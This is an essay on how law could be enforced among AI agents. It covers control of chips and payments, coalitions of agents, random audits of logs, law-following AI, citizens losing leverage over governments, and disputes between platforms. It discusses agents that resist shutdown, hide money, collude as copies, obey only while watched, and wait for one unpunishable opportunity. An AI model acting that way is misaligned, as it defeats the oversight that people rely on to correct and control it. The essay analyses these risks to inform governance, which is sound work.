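A judgment is useless if nobody can enforce it. The emperor's court ruled for Wilhelm von Grumbach against a bishop, but Grumbach could not make the bishop obey. An AI agent able to outwit investigators, hide its money and resist shutdown could ignore a ruling in the same way. Building a stronger AI to police the others doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to control that AI.

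An enforcer can restrain a cleverer agent by controlling something the agent needs. Agents need chips, a lot of electricity, and access to payments and networks. A cloud company, for example, can cut off service to a customer that is much better at mathematics than its staff. This approach works best while a few known companies own most of the large data centres, and less well against an agent that has spread to many small machines or persuaded people to protect it.

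Other agents can also help enforce the law. Suppose an enforcer has a strength of 15 and each of ten agents has a strength of 10. The enforcer can defeat any one of them, but not two acting together. If the other agents benefit from the law, they have reason to side with the enforcer against an agent that breaks it, as Grumbach's rivals sided with the emperor. But Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that copies of one model with the same goals would behave as a single decision-maker, in which case the ten could defeat the enforcer together. Keeping agents diverse, with different developers and owners, would therefore make law easier to enforce.

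### Obeying only while watched

Hanson sees it as an advantage that law does not require good motives. Arbel and colleagues similarly expect an A-corp to take precautions even if none of the AIs running it cares about the law. But an agent that obeys only to avoid penalties will break the law when it expects to escape them, such as when it can recognise that nobody is checking. Conscience, or at least habit and fear of shame, restrains most people when the police are absent.

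Inspectors can respond by keeping complete logs and checking at random, so that an agent cannot tell which actions they will examine. Software makes this easier because it can record everything an agent does, though Kolt warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Random checks can control small, repeated offences, but they cannot deter an agent that waits for one opportunity large enough to put it beyond punishment, and no court can correct that failure afterwards.

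Law and values can also be combined. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their owners demand them, which would make respect for law one of the agents' values. This is probably easier than agreeing on a complete set of values, because legislatures and courts have already settled many of the details. But developers would still have to know that the training had worked, a difficulty Hanson hoped law would avoid. It seems sensible to use law for ordinary disputes among many agents, and to require much stronger evidence about an agent's motives before giving it power that no court could take back.

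### Governments that no longer need their citizens

A legal order for AI agents also needs a government that wants to protect people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that modern states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did the work and paid the taxes, governments might neglect their people even if every AI agent obeyed the law.

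Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 per cent and can spend 10 on schools. If better schools raise citizens' output by 50, it collects another 15, for a net gain of 5. If machines do most of the work and better schools raise output by only 20, it collects another 6, for a net loss of 4. In Olson's terms, the government would still have an encompassing interest in total output, but its citizens would no longer produce much of that output, so data centres would be a better investment than schools.

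Democracies have reasons other than tax revenue to look after people. Retired voters, for example, pay little tax on wages and still receive generous pensions. Norway became rich from oil after 1969 without neglecting its citizens, which suggests that a new source of revenue does less harm where elections and courts are already secure. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies through a public fund, so their income would not depend on the government's goodwill.

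These are good replies for a country that keeps its elections. But Norway's rulers still relied on human officials, police and soldiers, who could refuse an order to ignore an election. A government whose officials and soldiers were machines would not face that restraint. A public fund would not remove the danger, because the government could confiscate it. Human ownership of A-corps would leave some people with an interest in limiting the government's power, but if ownership were concentrated, those people might protect only themselves.

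### Disputes between platforms

Andrea Baronchelli raised the possibility in November 2026 that several platforms, rather than one government, would each rule their own agents, with nobody to settle disputes between the platforms. A platform would have good reason to punish agents that cheated its own customers, but much less reason to act when one of its agents cheated another platform's customer, because it would be earning fees from the cheating.

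Chaffer and colleagues want judgments against agents to remain in force when the agents move between platforms. International trade has a similar arrangement under the New York Convention of 1958. Courts in more than 170 countries generally enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries, so a merchant who loses a case in Singapore usually cannot avoid paying by keeping his money in France. Platforms could agree to freeze the accounts of any agent that ignored another platform's judgment, much as the princes of Saxony let their neighbours pursue feuders across the border.

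Such an agreement suits platforms of similar size. If ten platforms each have a tenth of the customers, one that shelters cheats loses access to nine-tenths of the market when the others cut it off. A platform with 80 per cent of the customers could ignore the others, because they would lose more than it would by cutting it off. Governments could compel even a dominant platform to accept outside judgments if it had staff or assets in their territory, but they would have little power over one that ran entirely on a blockchain and had no identifiable owner.
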